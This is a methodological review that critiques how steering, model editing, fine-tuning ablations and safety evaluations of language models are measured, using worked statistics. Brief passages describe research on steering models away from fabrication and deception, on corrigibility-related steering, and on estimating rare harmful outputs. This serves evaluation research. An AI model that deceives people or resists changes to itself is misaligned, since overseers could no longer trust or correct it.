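In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, Becker, Chu and Lao try to reduce reversals by adjusting the steering strength. Their method uses the similarity between the concept in a prompt and the steering vector to set the centre and width of a bell curve. It then draws candidate strengths from the curve and keeps the one that works best.

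They report *direction accuracy*, the share of prompts whose logit difference moved in the intended direction, and an *effectiveness rate*, which counts only prompts where it moved at least 0.2 in that direction.

Their detailed results let readers compare the rates for each combination of vector and dataset. The table below averages the figures over ten datasets for one vector derived from questions about how the model was trained.

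| How the strength was set | Moved in the intended direction | Moved by at least 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 | 48% | 1.5% |
| Fixed at 3.88 | 48% | 26% |
| Chosen by the new method | 60% | 55% |

The first two rows have the same direction share, but the fixed strength produced a shift of at least 0.2 on about seventeen times as many prompts. The new method beats the fixed strength by 12 points on direction but by 29 points on effectiveness.

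The first row is a poor baseline, though. For these five strengths, the method counts a prompt as moved if its *average* change is in the intended direction. If that means the plain average, and a prompt responds roughly in proportion to the strength, the changes at −2 and +2 cancel, as do those at −1 and +1. The average is then close to zero, and its sign depends on small deviations from a linear response. We would therefore expect a direction share near one half and an effectiveness rate near zero whether or not the vector works.

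The new method also has an advantage because it chooses the steering strength by measuring how far each candidate moves the logit difference, which is also the measure of success. Unless the strength is chosen and tested on separate prompts, some of the improvement comes from selection.

Choosing the best vector for each dataset also raises the reported direction accuracy. The best of the ten vectors averages 74% across datasets, but most of the ten were built for some other behaviour. The average is 60% over all 100 vector-dataset combinations, and 57% when each vector is used on the behaviour it was built for. For questions about cooperating with other AI systems, the matching vector moved only 45% of prompts in the intended direction, while a vector for accepting a more helpful and harmless goal moved 77%. A high direction share may therefore show that a vector raises the desired answers,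 but not that it represents the behaviour it is named after.

The two rates differ most in a row for TruthfulQA, where one entry for the five-strength average has a direction accuracy of 94.1% and an effectiveness rate of 23.5%. All the percentages in that row are multiples of one seventeenth, so they seem to come from 17 questions, of which 16 moved in the intended direction and 4 moved by at least 0.2. At least one other entry must be wrong, because its effectiveness rate of 70.6% is higher than its direction accuracy of 64.2%, which the definitions rule out. According to the paper's conclusion, 77% of results showed "pronounced" changes, but 77% is close to its best direction accuracies, and no effectiveness rate in the detailed results is above 72%.

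Neither rate shows how many prompts fell by 0.2 or more. In the second row of the table, 26% of prompts rose by at least that much, and about half moved the wrong way or not at all. The prompts that fell could have fallen by 0.05 or by 5. Computing the matching rate for falls would take no extra experiments.

### Moving every prompt by breaking the model

Steering at ordinary strengths failed on about a quarter of the prompts. Becker and colleagues say that a strength of 8 improved the numbers while making the output worse. It almost always shifted the logit difference, but the text often became incoherent or strayed off topic.

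Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that at extreme steering strengths, the output scores come to depend on the vector instead of the prompt. If the vector favours the target answer over the alternative, nearly every prompt then has a high logit difference, and nearly every change is positive. But the logit difference compares only two possible next words. Suppose the target starts with a logit of 12 and the alternative with 13. Strong steering lowers them to 4 and 2, while some unrelated word stays at 9. The logit difference has gone from −1 to +2, so the usual metrics count the prompt as having moved towards the target, moved by more than 0.2 and flipped to the target. But the unrelated word is now about 150 times as likely as the target, and the model will write that word instead.

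Raising the strength until the direction share approaches 100% can therefore select a setting at which the model no longer answers the question. Checking the quality of the text or tracking the combined probability of the two valid answers prevents this. Requiring a minimum shift does not, because the shifts at that setting are large.

In a smaller test on a single behaviour, the trade-off between accuracy and coherence had not yet appeared. As the chosen strength rose from 3.0 to 4.2, direction accuracy rose unevenly from 40% to 62%, while coherence, as rated by a model, stayed between 3.7 and 3.9 out of 5. Across behaviours, those with higher chosen strengths did not tend to have higher accuracy.

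### Readable but hard to steer

A vector can reliably separate two kinds of prompts and still have little effect on what the model does. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the "realization effect", in which people who gamble or invest tend to take more risk after an open loss, such as a fallen share they haven't sold, and less after a settled one. They wrote matched pairs of scenarios that differed in whether the outcome was open or settled, and took the average difference in Gemma 3 4B's activations at layer 18.

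They first checked whether this direction separated the two versions of new scenarios. The settled version scored higher in 91% of 756 new pairs, and in 81% of another 324 pairs where the model had to place a bet or choose an investment risk. These percentages count only which version scored higher, so they make the two sets look similar. However, the average gap between the versions was 413 units in the first set and 137 in the second, about two thirds smaller when the model had to make a decision.

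They then steered the model on the 648 scenarios in those 324 pairs. It had to give a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5.

| Steering strength | Mean change in wager (francs) | Mean change in risk preference |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.8 | +0.09 |
| +50 | +7.2 | +0.01 |
| +75 | +8.2 | −0.03 |
| +100 | +15.2 | −0.05 |
| +150 | +12.8 | −0.08 |

The median change was zero for both outcomes at every strength. The average wager rose whether steering was towards "open" or towards "settled". If the direction controlled risk-taking, one should have raised wagers and the other lowered them. Walsh and Barkett conclude that the direction does not reliably control the model's choices, at least at this layer.

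A median change of zero means that no more than half of the wagers rose and no more than half fell. If 12 of 478 wagers had risen by 500 francs and the rest had not changed, the mean change would be +12.6 francs and the median zero. The same two figures could come from a model in which 45% of wagers rose and 40% fell. Steering would have changed few wagers in the first case and most of them in the second. Reporting how many wagers rose, fell and stayed the same, along with the mean and median, would distinguish the two cases.

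The effect of steering could be measured in only 473 to 483 of the 648 scenarios, because the model had to give a valid wager both with and without steering. If steering disrupts the answer format most on the prompts it affects most, the remaining scenarios will understate its effect. Results for answers that contained exactly two numbers, as the instructions required, also had small means and zero medians.

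In a side experiment, the model labelled each scenario as REALIZED or PAPER (that is, open). The share labelled REALIZED was 14.0% without steering, 19.8% at a strength of +100 and 12.0% at −100. These shifts are in the predicted directions, but accuracy was 52.0%, 51.5% and 51.2% respectively, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Half of the scenarios were settled and half were open, so the rates for each half can be calculated from the two sets of percentages. Steering at +100 raised the share labelled REALIZED from 16% to about 21% among the settled scenarios, and from 12% to about 18% among the open ones. Adding the same vector to every prompt should have this effect, because it makes one label more likely whether or not that label is correct. This corrects some answers and spoils others. Accuracy near 50% therefore shows that the model could hardly do the task even without steering,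 not that steering failed.

The shift was small, a net change of about 38 out of 648 labels. The experiment also used a slightly different version of the direction, and some prompts mistakenly included the instructions twice. Walsh and Barkett treat the experiment only as a diagnostic check. It suggests that the direction has some effect on how the model labels a scenario, even though it doesn't reliably affect how much the model bets.

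### Newer models and free text

Most of these results come from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and Braun and colleagues' reversal rates come from one model released in 2023. The evidence on newer and larger models is mostly about averages. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues added Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B and found that average slopes were highly correlated across all their models, so the same behaviours were easy or hard to steer in Llama 3.1 70B as in Llama 2 7B, which is a tenth of its size.

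In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended the search for predictors to six Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance of the activations within the two groups. Its correlation with the steerability slope was 0.76, and still 0.74 after they adjusted for differences between datasets or between layers. Braun's measure of agreement predicted the slope almost as well.

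To investigate why, they built artificial activations in which they knew the behaviour's true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked how well the steering vector recovered that direction (rank correlation 0.91). The ratio had little or no relation to how crowded the artificial space was with other features.

This supports Braun's explanation in newer models, but some of the correlation may reflect the vector's length instead of the quality of its direction. The slope measures the change per unit of steering strength, and one unit adds the vector at its full length. A longer vector therefore tends to produce both a steeper slope and a higher signal-to-noise ratio. Reversal rates would be a better test because they depend less on the vector's length, but Bhattarai and Alhanai fitted their slopes to the average logit difference, which does not show how many prompts reversed.

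For newer models, Becker and colleagues report that their method had a direction accuracy of 62% on Llama 3 8B, 94% on Llama 3.2 3B and 88% on Llama 3.2 1B. On Llama 3 8B, the other 38% of prompts reversed or stayed the same, close to the one third that Braun and colleagues found in Llama 2. Reversals show no sign here of disappearing as models get larger, though three figures are too few to establish a trend.

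All of these experiments used questions with two fixed answers, but people who steer a model usually want to change what it writes. Tan and colleagues justified the format by citing earlier work in which steering usually had similar effects on fixed answers and open-ended text. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, showed that the effects can differ. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat toward accepting changes to itself, then asked it to authorize a change to a more formal tone. Its answer was "Yes, I authorize this change" when the prompt gave options A and B, but without the options it answered that it could not change its tone without proper authorization. This is a single example, but an item of this kind would count as a success in any of the two-option studies.

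Steering can also have a large effect that doesn't show in the generated text. In another example, Pres and colleagues steered the model to be short-sighted and gave it a sentence about a "farsighted individual" choosing between a car now and a better one in a year. The model continued with "latter", the patient choice. But steering had raised the probability of "immediate" as the next word from at most 0.4% to 39%, equal to that of "latter". Scoring only the one generated answer would miss this change, and a second sample might well have been "immediate".

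To measure such shifts more systematically, they took 50 open-ended prompts per behaviour and used GPT-4 to write two continuations for each, one that showed the behaviour and one that did not. They then calculated how steering changed the rescaled average log-likelihood of each kind of continuation. On the quarter of examples where the unsteered model had the weakest preference for the truth, a method for improving truthfulness raised this measure by 0.08 for truthful continuations and lowered it by 0.08 for false ones. On the equivalent quarter, the vector for short-sightedness lowered it by 0.05 for continuations that were not short-sighted, but also lowered it by 0.02 for those that were.

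The gap between the two kinds of continuation still widened by 0.03 in favour of short-sightedness, even though the model had become less likely to write the short-sighted text. A measure based only on this gap would record a success, so Pres and colleagues report the change for each kind separately. Their figures are averages, so they don't show on how many of the 50 prompts steering worked as intended.

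More recent experiments have found sizeable average effects in free text, including stories that Jung and colleagues generated with a 32-billion-parameter model. Because generated text varies between attempts, measuring a reversal rate comparable to those for two fixed answers would require several texts per prompt in each condition.

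## Model editing and fine-tuning

For a given experiment, steering papers rarely report both how often the output shifted in the intended direction and how large the shift was. An influential early model-editing paper reported both measures for every method it tested, and the two sometimes rank the methods in opposite orders.

### Inserting a false fact

Meng and colleagues developed their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), to test a theory about where GPT models store facts. They treated one matrix in a middle layer as a lookup table, in which the activations for a subject's name are the key and the matrix's output is the stored value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they

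1. averaged the key for "Space Needle" over texts with different openings,
2. searched for a value that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing its general description of the Space Needle, and
3. altered the matrix so that the key retrieves the new value, with as little disturbance as possible to everything else stored there.

They then compiled CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts to insert. Each record has two paraphrases of the edited statement and ten prompts about neighbours (similar subjects for which the old answer is correct, such as other buildings in Seattle).

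The *Efficacy Score* is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one. The *Efficacy Magnitude* is the new answer's probability minus the old answer's, averaged over edits. The paraphrase versions apply the same formulas to the reworded prompts. The neighbourhood versions swap the two answers, because the old answer should remain more probable on those prompts. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records, with magnitudes in percentage points.

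| Method | Efficacy score | Efficacy magnitude | Paraphrase score | Paraphrase magnitude | Neighbourhood score | Neighbourhood magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | −4.8 | 24.7% | −5.0 | 78.1% | +5.0 |
| KE | 84.3% | +33.9 | 75.4% | +14.6 | 30.9% | −11.0 |
| MEND | 99.1% | +70.9 | 65.4% | +12.2 | 37.9% | −11.6 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | +91.5 | 48.7% | +28.9 | 70.3% | +3.5 |
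| ROME | 100.0% | +97.9 | 96.4% | +62.7 | 75.4% | +4.2 |

KE and MEND each train a second network that turns a new fact into a change to the model's weights. Constrained fine-tuning trains the model on the new fact but limits how much any weight can change.

The score counts items that ended on the desired side, wherever they began, which is why the unedited model scores 22.2%. Another method, Knowledge Neurons, scored 28.7%, only 6.5 points higher. The neighbourhood score should also be compared with the unedited model's. ROME's 75.4% means that 24.6% of neighbours were on the wrong side after editing, but 21.9% of neighbours were on the wrong side before any edit.

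The magnitude describes only the edited model, so it doesn't measure item-level change either. Readers can get the mean change by subtracting the first row, which gives 75.7 points for MEND and 96.3 for constrained fine-tuning, but they can't recover the share of items that moved in the predicted direction. An edit that raises the new answer's probability from 0.1% to 3% while the old answer's stays at 5% has moved the item as predicted, but the score counts it as a failure.

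### A tie and a reversal

MEND and constrained fine-tuning both have an efficacy score of 99.1%, which is too close to the maximum of 100% to distinguish them, but their efficacy magnitudes differ by more than 20 points.

A user would notice that difference. The probabilities of the old and new answers add up to at most 100%, so MEND's average lead of 70.9 points means that the new answer has an average probability between 70.9% and 85.5%. For constrained fine-tuning, the range is 91.5% to 95.8%. If the model samples its answers, it will fail to give the new answer on 15% to 29% of attempts after a MEND edit and on 4% to 9% after constrained fine-tuning.

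On paraphrases, the two metrics rank the methods in opposite order. KE puts the new answer ahead on 75.4% of prompts and constrained fine-tuning on only 48.7%, but the magnitude, which is the new answer's average lead across all prompts, is 14.6 points for KE and 28.9 for constrained fine-tuning. Prompts where the old answer stays ahead can only lower this average, so where constrained fine-tuning succeeded, the new answer led by an average of at least 28.9/0.487, or 59 points. The same calculation gives a minimum of 19 points for KE. If the old answer led by 5 points on average wherever it stayed ahead, the new answer's average lead on the other prompts would be 65 points for constrained fine-tuning and 21 for KE.

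Constrained fine-tuning therefore tends to carry a new fact over to a paraphrase strongly or not at all, while KE carries it over more often but weakly. The two metrics also rank methods in opposite orders in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), where MEND scores higher than constrained fine-tuning on the paraphrase score (53.6% to 47.9%) but lower on magnitude (11.0 to 30.4).

Before editing, the old answer led the new one by an average of only 5 points, so a small change in probability is often enough to reverse their order. As with very strong steering, the score can also count an edit as a success when a third answer is more probable than both.

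Meng and colleagues' overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores and leaves out the magnitudes. They also asked 15 volunteers to compare texts from edited models. The volunteers were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's text as constrained fine-tuning's when judging which was more consistent with the new fact. They found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, although the automatic fluency measure gave the two methods almost identical values.

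### What later papers kept

Later papers mostly kept reporting the score but not the magnitude. Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, are an exception. They edit a model without changing its weights by stating the new fact in the prompt and replacing some of the activations that encode the old one. They use only facts that the model already recalls correctly, so its score before editing is 0% and every success is a change from the old answer to the new one.

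One row of their results is impossible under their definitions of the metrics. When they stated the fact as a question and answer, without replacing activations, the score was 0.192 and the magnitude was 0.231. Each item adds at most 1 to the magnitude's total when the new answer is ahead and nothing when it is behind, so the magnitude can't exceed the score. Another row, with a score of 0.143 and a magnitude of 0.132, is possible only if the new answer's average lead, where it led, was at least 0.92 out of a possible 1. Readers could not have noticed either oddity if the paper had reported only one metric.

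Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *EAMET*, object that the score is too lenient, and count an edit as successful only if the new answer is the model's top choice. They also put unrelated text in front of many of the test prompts, since users rarely ask for a fact with no context. After they inserted 200 facts into Llama 2 7B with MEMIT, an established method, 98.5% of the new answers were the top choice on the bare prompts. This fell to 84.2% with five extra tokens in front and 77.4% with fifty.

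Meng and colleagues had already used top-answer accuracy on a second dataset. Dai and colleagues also kept the old comparison of two probabilities for CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts.

The choice between the two counts can determine which method scores best. In *HiEdit*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) made 8,000 sequential edits to Llama-3-8B and scored the CounterFact results with both counts.

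| Method | New answer beats the old one | New answer is the top choice |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.2% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 65.2% | 0.3% |
| ROME | 59.3% | 1.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 73.1% | 11.6% |
| HiEdit | 66.5% | 31.7% |

AlphaEdit leads by 6.5 points on the first measure and trails by 20 points on the second. Fine-tuning put the new answer ahead of the old one on nearly two thirds of the facts, but the new answer was the top choice less often than in the unedited model.

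Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the way the usual calculation trims the two answers to the same length. A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that a model wrecked by thousands of edits may give both answers tiny and more or less arbitrary probabilities, so the new answer will be the more probable one about half the time. ROME's results fit this explanation, with 59.3% for the edited facts and 48.5% for the neighbours.

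The stricter count still ignores how probable the new answer is. A new answer with a probability of 34% passes if its two rivals have 33% each, while one with 49% fails against a rival with 51%. Reporting the probabilities would show that the second edit is stronger. The old score is also still in use. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an efficacy score of 96.1% and a paraphrase score of 83.1% after 2,000 edits to OLMo-2, alongside separate efficacy and generalization figures of 83.0% and 44.3%.

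### Negated questions and lost skills

All of these metrics, whether direction-only or magnitude-aware, depend on the same few kinds of prompt. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried other kinds in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, making 2,000 edits with each of nine methods. One edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. They then prompted the edited model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that had learned the new fact should not answer "English".

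They also turned each new fact into a statement and asked the model whether it was true. The table shows their results for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B. The first two columns count only exact matches with the new answer.

| Dataset | New answer to the normal prompt | New answer to the negated prompt | Judged the new fact true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 64.6% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 64.4% |
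| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 60.9% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 32.8% |

The other eight methods gave similar results. Liu and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, editing the model with "is not English". When asked the normal question, the edited model still gave the negated answer, such as "English", on 81.5% of the Multi-CounterFact items. They conclude that editing mostly links a name to a word, and that the words in between have little effect.

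An efficacy magnitude would not have revealed the problem, because it measures how strongly the model prefers the new answer on prompts where that answer is correct. A crude link between "Darrieux" and "English" would score very well. Detecting the problem requires prompts where the predicted preference is reversed.

The evidence doesn't fully support the paper's claim that all methods "collapse entirely" on all four datasets. On Wiki-Counterfact, Llama models edited with the nine methods gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of negated prompts. MEMIT's rate on that dataset rises from 6.2% to 80.3% under the older metric, which compares two probabilities, so the size of the failure depends on how it is measured.

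The results also lack a row for the unedited model. Darrieux's mother tongue was French, so "is not English" is true, and an unedited model might well produce it. Some of the apparent failures could therefore be answers the model would have given without the edit.

In the true-or-false test, Liu and colleagues left out statements that the model called true both before and after editing but kept those that went from true to false, which biases the success rate downward. Suppose the model first calls 60 of 100 statements false and 40 true. After editing, it calls 30 of the 60 true and 10 of the 40 false. The edit worked on 50% of the statements first called false, but the paper's rule gives 30 out of 70, or 43%, because it counts the 10 new failures and leaves out the 30 statements that stayed true. Even so, this bias is unlikely to explain a fall from 96.7% to 32.8%.

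Kwon and colleagues document damage to unrelated skills, a different failure that the usual metrics don't detect because neighbourhood prompts resemble the edited facts. Many editing methods protect the activation patterns that occur when the model processes Wikipedia text, which contains little code or step-by-step arithmetic. After 20,000 edits with AlphaEdit, Qwen3-8B solved 10.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. When Kwon and colleagues instead protected the patterns from text the model generates itself, the model solved 79.9%.

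### One training run is one replication

Meng and colleagues inserted one fact at a time, so their 7,500 records are 7,500 separate trials of the editing procedure. When researchers make thousands of edits to the same model, the results all depend on the condition of that one model. In the experiment with 8,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B, three methods scored 0% on every CounterFact measure, a sign that the damage had spread through the whole model.

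Fine-tuning studies have the same structure. An *ablation* compares a model trained with the full recipe to one trained without some part of it, such as a dataset. Even if the test has thousands of items, the experiment compares only two training runs.

Suppose the full recipe scores 2 points higher on 5,000 questions, and the two models differ on 20% of them. The standard error over questions is √(0.2/5,000), or 0.63 points, so a paired test gives p = 0.002. Now suppose that accuracy varies across training seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between two runs of the same recipe then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points, so a gap of 2 points or more would appear about one time in three.

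The p-value of 0.002 is correct for the narrower claim that these two models differ in accuracy on questions of this kind. That is enough for a company choosing which of the two to release. But the claim that the ingredient improves accuracy is about the training recipe, so the improvement has to hold when the models are retrained.

With *S* pairs of runs and *n* questions, the variance of the mean change is

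run variance / *S* + question variance / *n* + remaining variance / (*S* × *n*)

The run variance comes from shifts that affect a whole run, and the question variance comes from real differences in the ingredient's effect between questions. The remaining variance is specific to one question in one pair of runs. Adding questions reduces only the last two terms. In the example, going from 5,000 to 50,000 questions lowers the total standard error from 2.2 points to 2.1. Using five pairs of runs on the original 5,000 questions would lower it to about 1 point.

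The simplest valid analysis averages over the questions first, leaving one number per pair of runs. Suppose five pairs give gains of +2.9, +0.4, +3.1, −0.8 and +1.9 points. The mean is +1.5, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +3.6 and a t-test p-value of 0.12. Treating the 25,000 pairs of answers as independent would give p = 0.0000001. If using the same seed doesn't give the two versions anything in common, such as the order of the training data, the pairing is arbitrary and a two-sample test on the ten averages is better.

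A direction-only test is of little use at this level. Four of the five gains are positive, which gives a sign test p-value of 0.38. The p-value cannot fall below 0.05 with fewer than six pairs of runs.

The runs can also measure effects on single questions. Averaging a question's yes/no outcomes over the five runs of each version gives a score in steps of 0.2. If a question is answered correctly in four runs with the ingredient and two without it, the ingredient's effect on that question is +0.4. For a confidence interval on the mean, a bootstrap can resample runs and questions separately, or a multilevel model can include a term for each.

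### Ablations in two editing papers

Editing papers often include ablations of their own methods, and interpreting the results depends heavily on the variation between runs. Dai and colleagues insert 10,000 facts at once, with two extra terms in the objective that keep the stored values for similar facts similar. They removed each term in turn, and also ran the full method with the facts in three random orders because it processes facts one by one.

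On ZsRE, the full method scored 89.5% with the facts in their original order and 87.0% to 87.6% in random orders. Removing one term lowered the score by about 1 point, less than reordering the facts did. Removing the other lowered it to 86.5%, which is 3 points below the full method's score in the original order but about 1 point or less below its scores in the random orders. The original order groups facts about the same subject, which may favor the full method, so the ablation needs to be repeated in the other orders to show how much the second term contributes.

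On CounterFact, the four orders of the facts gave scores within 0.9 points of one another. Removing the first term lowered the score by 6 points, a drop that the order of the facts is unlikely to explain.

Wang and colleagues train a network to choose which layers to edit, and reward it when editing only those layers works better than editing all of them. Their ablation replaces this reward with a simpler one and gives one result for each of the eight combinations of two language models, two network designs and two datasets. The original reward raised efficacy in seven of the eight (sign test, p = 0.07). The differences range from −1.2 to +9.6 points, with a mean of +2.9.

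The seven gains include three of only 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6 points, which could easily turn into losses in a second training run. Three of the four largest gains come from one model, Gemma-2-9B. Two or three more runs per combination would show which small differences are real and whether the reward helps much outside Gemma.

### Equal scores, different answers

An ablation that fixes as many answers as it breaks leaves the average score unchanged. The difference between the two models compared on Winogrande is similar. Only separate counts of fixed and broken answers show that the gains and losses cancel.

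Some of those flips would occur without any ablation, because two runs of the same recipe also differ on some questions. If the two versions differ on 200 questions, removing the ingredient has changed little when two seeds of the full recipe differ on 180, but a great deal when they differ on only 40. Papers should therefore report the number of flips between seeds beside the number between versions. Sampling each answer only once adds further flips, because the same model can answer a question differently each time.

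With five runs of each version, researchers can count the questions answered correctly in all five runs of one version and none of the other. Suppose 100 questions are answered correctly in exactly five of the ten runs. If the ingredient makes no difference, any five runs are equally likely to be the correct ones. Of the 252 ways to choose five runs from ten, two consist of all the runs of one version, so the expected number of such questions is about 100 × 2/252, or 0.8. Thirty would be strong evidence that the ingredient changes answers, even if 15 favour each version and the average score is the same.

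Questions within a run aren't independent, so the p-value should come from regrouping whole runs. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. Researchers count the clean separations for every split, and the p-value is the fraction of splits that give at least as many as the real one. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/126, or about 0.008.

The count of clean separations misses many real effects. If removing an ingredient lowers the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 20%, all five runs with the ingredient will be right and all five without it wrong only about 19% of the time (0.9⁵ × 0.8⁵). A magnitude-aware version of the test loses less information. It squares the change in each question's average over the runs, adds up the squares, and compares the total with the totals from the other 125 splits of the runs. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling, so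 the test can detect an ingredient that helps on some questions and hurts equally on others.

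## Safety interventions and rare severe failures

Safety interventions target the small fraction of a model's answers that are harmful, which range from a rude remark to working instructions for a weapon. Researchers often turn harm into a yes/no outcome by applying a cut-off to a judge model's score. The direction share and the mean can therefore both look good while a few answers become much more dangerous.

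Suppose a judge scores the harmfulness of 1,000 answers from 0 to 100. An intervention lowers the score by 1 point on 950 prompts and raises it by 30 points on the other 50. 95% of the answers improve, but the rises total 1,500 points and the falls only 950, so the mean score rises by 0.55 points. The sign test and the signed-rank test would both strongly favour the intervention. The mean correctly shows a net increase in harm, but 0.55 looks negligible on a 100-point scale and doesn't reveal that the answers to one prompt in twenty got 30 points worse.

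If the 950 scores fall by 2 points instead of 1, mean harm falls by 0.4. Both the share and the mean now show an improvement, although the other 50 prompts are still 30 points worse.

In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove a general version of this for fine-tuning. Even if no item improves, a limit of 1 point on the average degradation allows almost one item in fifteen to degrade by more than 15 points. If some items improve, their gains can offset even more severe losses.

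The worst failures may also be too rare to appear in a test. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts, a test with one answer to each of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of finding none. Over 100 million answers, the same model would give about 1,000 dangerous ones. Even if an intervention made such failures ten times as common, the test would still have a 90% chance of finding none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs, to inform decisions about deploying models with hundreds of millions of users.

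### Tail summaries and severity weights

A tail summary describes only the worst outcomes. The table shows several summaries of the example in which mean harm falls by 0.4, assuming every prompt starts with a score of 10.

| Summary of the harm scores | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 9.6 |
| Median | 10 | 8 |
| 90th percentile | 10 | 8 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 10 | 40 |
| Prompts scoring 30 or more | 0 | 50 |
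| Mean of the squared scores | 100 | 141 |

The 90th percentile does not show the damage because only 5% of prompts got worse. The mean of the worst 5%, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk, covers all of these prompts. The mean of the worst 10% would be 24, so researchers should choose the percentage before they see the results.

A tail summary of the scores still doesn't change when prompts swap scores, for example when 50 prompts rise from 10 to 40 and 50 others fall from 40 to 10. Counting newly harmful items, which were acceptable without the intervention but are harmful with it, shows the 50 that got worse.

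Entesari and Fazlyab build a limit on regressions into training. They measure how much fine-tuning lowers the log-likelihood of each safe answer, and they want no more than 5% of safety examples to degrade by more than 0.1. Gradient-based training can't use this count directly because it changes in jumps, so they replace it with a formula that is always at least as large. With their settings, the formula equals ten times the average degradation, with improvements counted as zero. An example that degrades by 1 therefore counts as much as ten that degrade by 0.1, and gains on easy examples can't offset losses on others. The paper presents the method as a limit on how often regressions happen, but in practice it also penalizes their size. They report that the method consistently outperformed existing defences on three models, in tests where half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful.

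Severity weights keep all the items but count the worst ones more heavily. Squaring the scores, as in the last row of the table, is a simple way to do this. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific safety risks, uses a more detailed formula:

harm = *H* × *R* × (*E* + *N*) / 8

*H* is the hazard level of the question, from 1 to 5. *R* is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it doesn't. *E* and *N* rate the answer from 1 to 4 on how easily someone could carry it out and how much new risk it adds. An answer with top ratings scores 5 at the highest hazard level and 1 at the lowest, so one such answer at the highest level counts as much as five at the lowest. Someone who thinks the most hazardous answers are a thousand times as bad as the least hazardous needs different weights, and those weights could change which of two models looks safer.

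Researchers can avoid choosing weights by reporting each severity level separately. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper on training models to give safe answers instead of flat refusals, sorts unsafe answers into four levels, from negligible to high. With the new training, the high-severity share fell most clearly on malicious prompts. These are shares of unsafe answers only, so readers also need the overall rate of unsafe answers to interpret them. If that rate fell from 10% to 5% while the high-severity share rose from 10% to 30%, high-severity answers would rise from 1% to 1.5% of all answers.

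### Cut-offs on a judge's score

With a cut-off, a change in score counts only if it crosses the cut-off, whatever its size. The four invented prompts below use a cut-off of 50.

| Harm score without | Harm score with | Change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 49 | −2 | Harmful, then harmless |
| 52 | 48 | −4 | Harmful, then harmless |
| 55 | 95 | +40 | Harmful both times |
| 5 | 45 | +40 | Harmless both times |

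The harmful rate falls from three in four to one in four, while the average score rises by 18.5 points.

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, studied changes in scores that pass/fail verdicts miss. If the cut-off is 50 and an intervention multiplies every score's distance from it by 1.5, a score of 60 becomes 65 and a score of 40 becomes 35, but no verdict changes. Cole applied 14 stretches of this kind to a judge's scores on mathematics and science answers, one grading criterion at a time, and the verdicts revealed none of them. When a third grade was added for partly meeting a criterion, a test on 1,024 answers had at least a 96.5% chance of detecting each stretch. This figure assumes that both distributions are known in advance, so a test in practice would do worse. Cole recommends keeping at least three grades, but notes that they still miss movement within a grade.

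The results also depend on where the cut-off is. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave four judge models a more lenient rubric and found that they changed between 32% and 70.5% of their verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. Using the same rubric with and without the intervention only partly solves this. In the example where 50 prompts rise from 10 to 40, a cut-off of 30 gives 50 newly harmful prompts and a cut-off of 50 gives none.

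Still, a judge model may be better at placing an answer above or below a cut-off than at scoring it precisely. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, a person rated 120 answers that a judge model had also scored from 0 to 100. The two agreed on whether the score was at least 50 for 85% of the fabrication ratings (making things up) and 82% of the omission ratings (leaving out relevant facts). They agreed much less on exact scores, mainly among answers that both considered deceptive. Some of the score changes that a cut-off discards are therefore noise in the judge's scoring.

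The same paper uses the cut-off to measure how well steering suppresses fabrication in Llama 3.1 70B. It counts how many of the scenarios that scored at least 50 without steering fall below 50 with it. At a strength of −1, a direction derived from instructed deception moved 96.55% of them below 50, and one derived from spontaneous deception moved 86.2%. These percentages match 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios. Random directions moved 35% below 50 on average.

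The 35% is high because scenarios that start above the cut-off can only stay there or flip to honest. The count leaves out scenarios that start below 50 and rise above it.

The spontaneous direction flipped 86% of the deceptive scenarios, but the average fabrication score over all scenarios fell by only 42%, from 6.2 to 3.6. Even if the four scenarios that didn't flip each scored 100, they would account for less than half of the remaining score. The rest came from scores below the cut-off, newly deceptive scenarios, or both. Reporting the number of newly deceptive scenarios would show how much each contributed.

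### Safety costs of making a model more helpful

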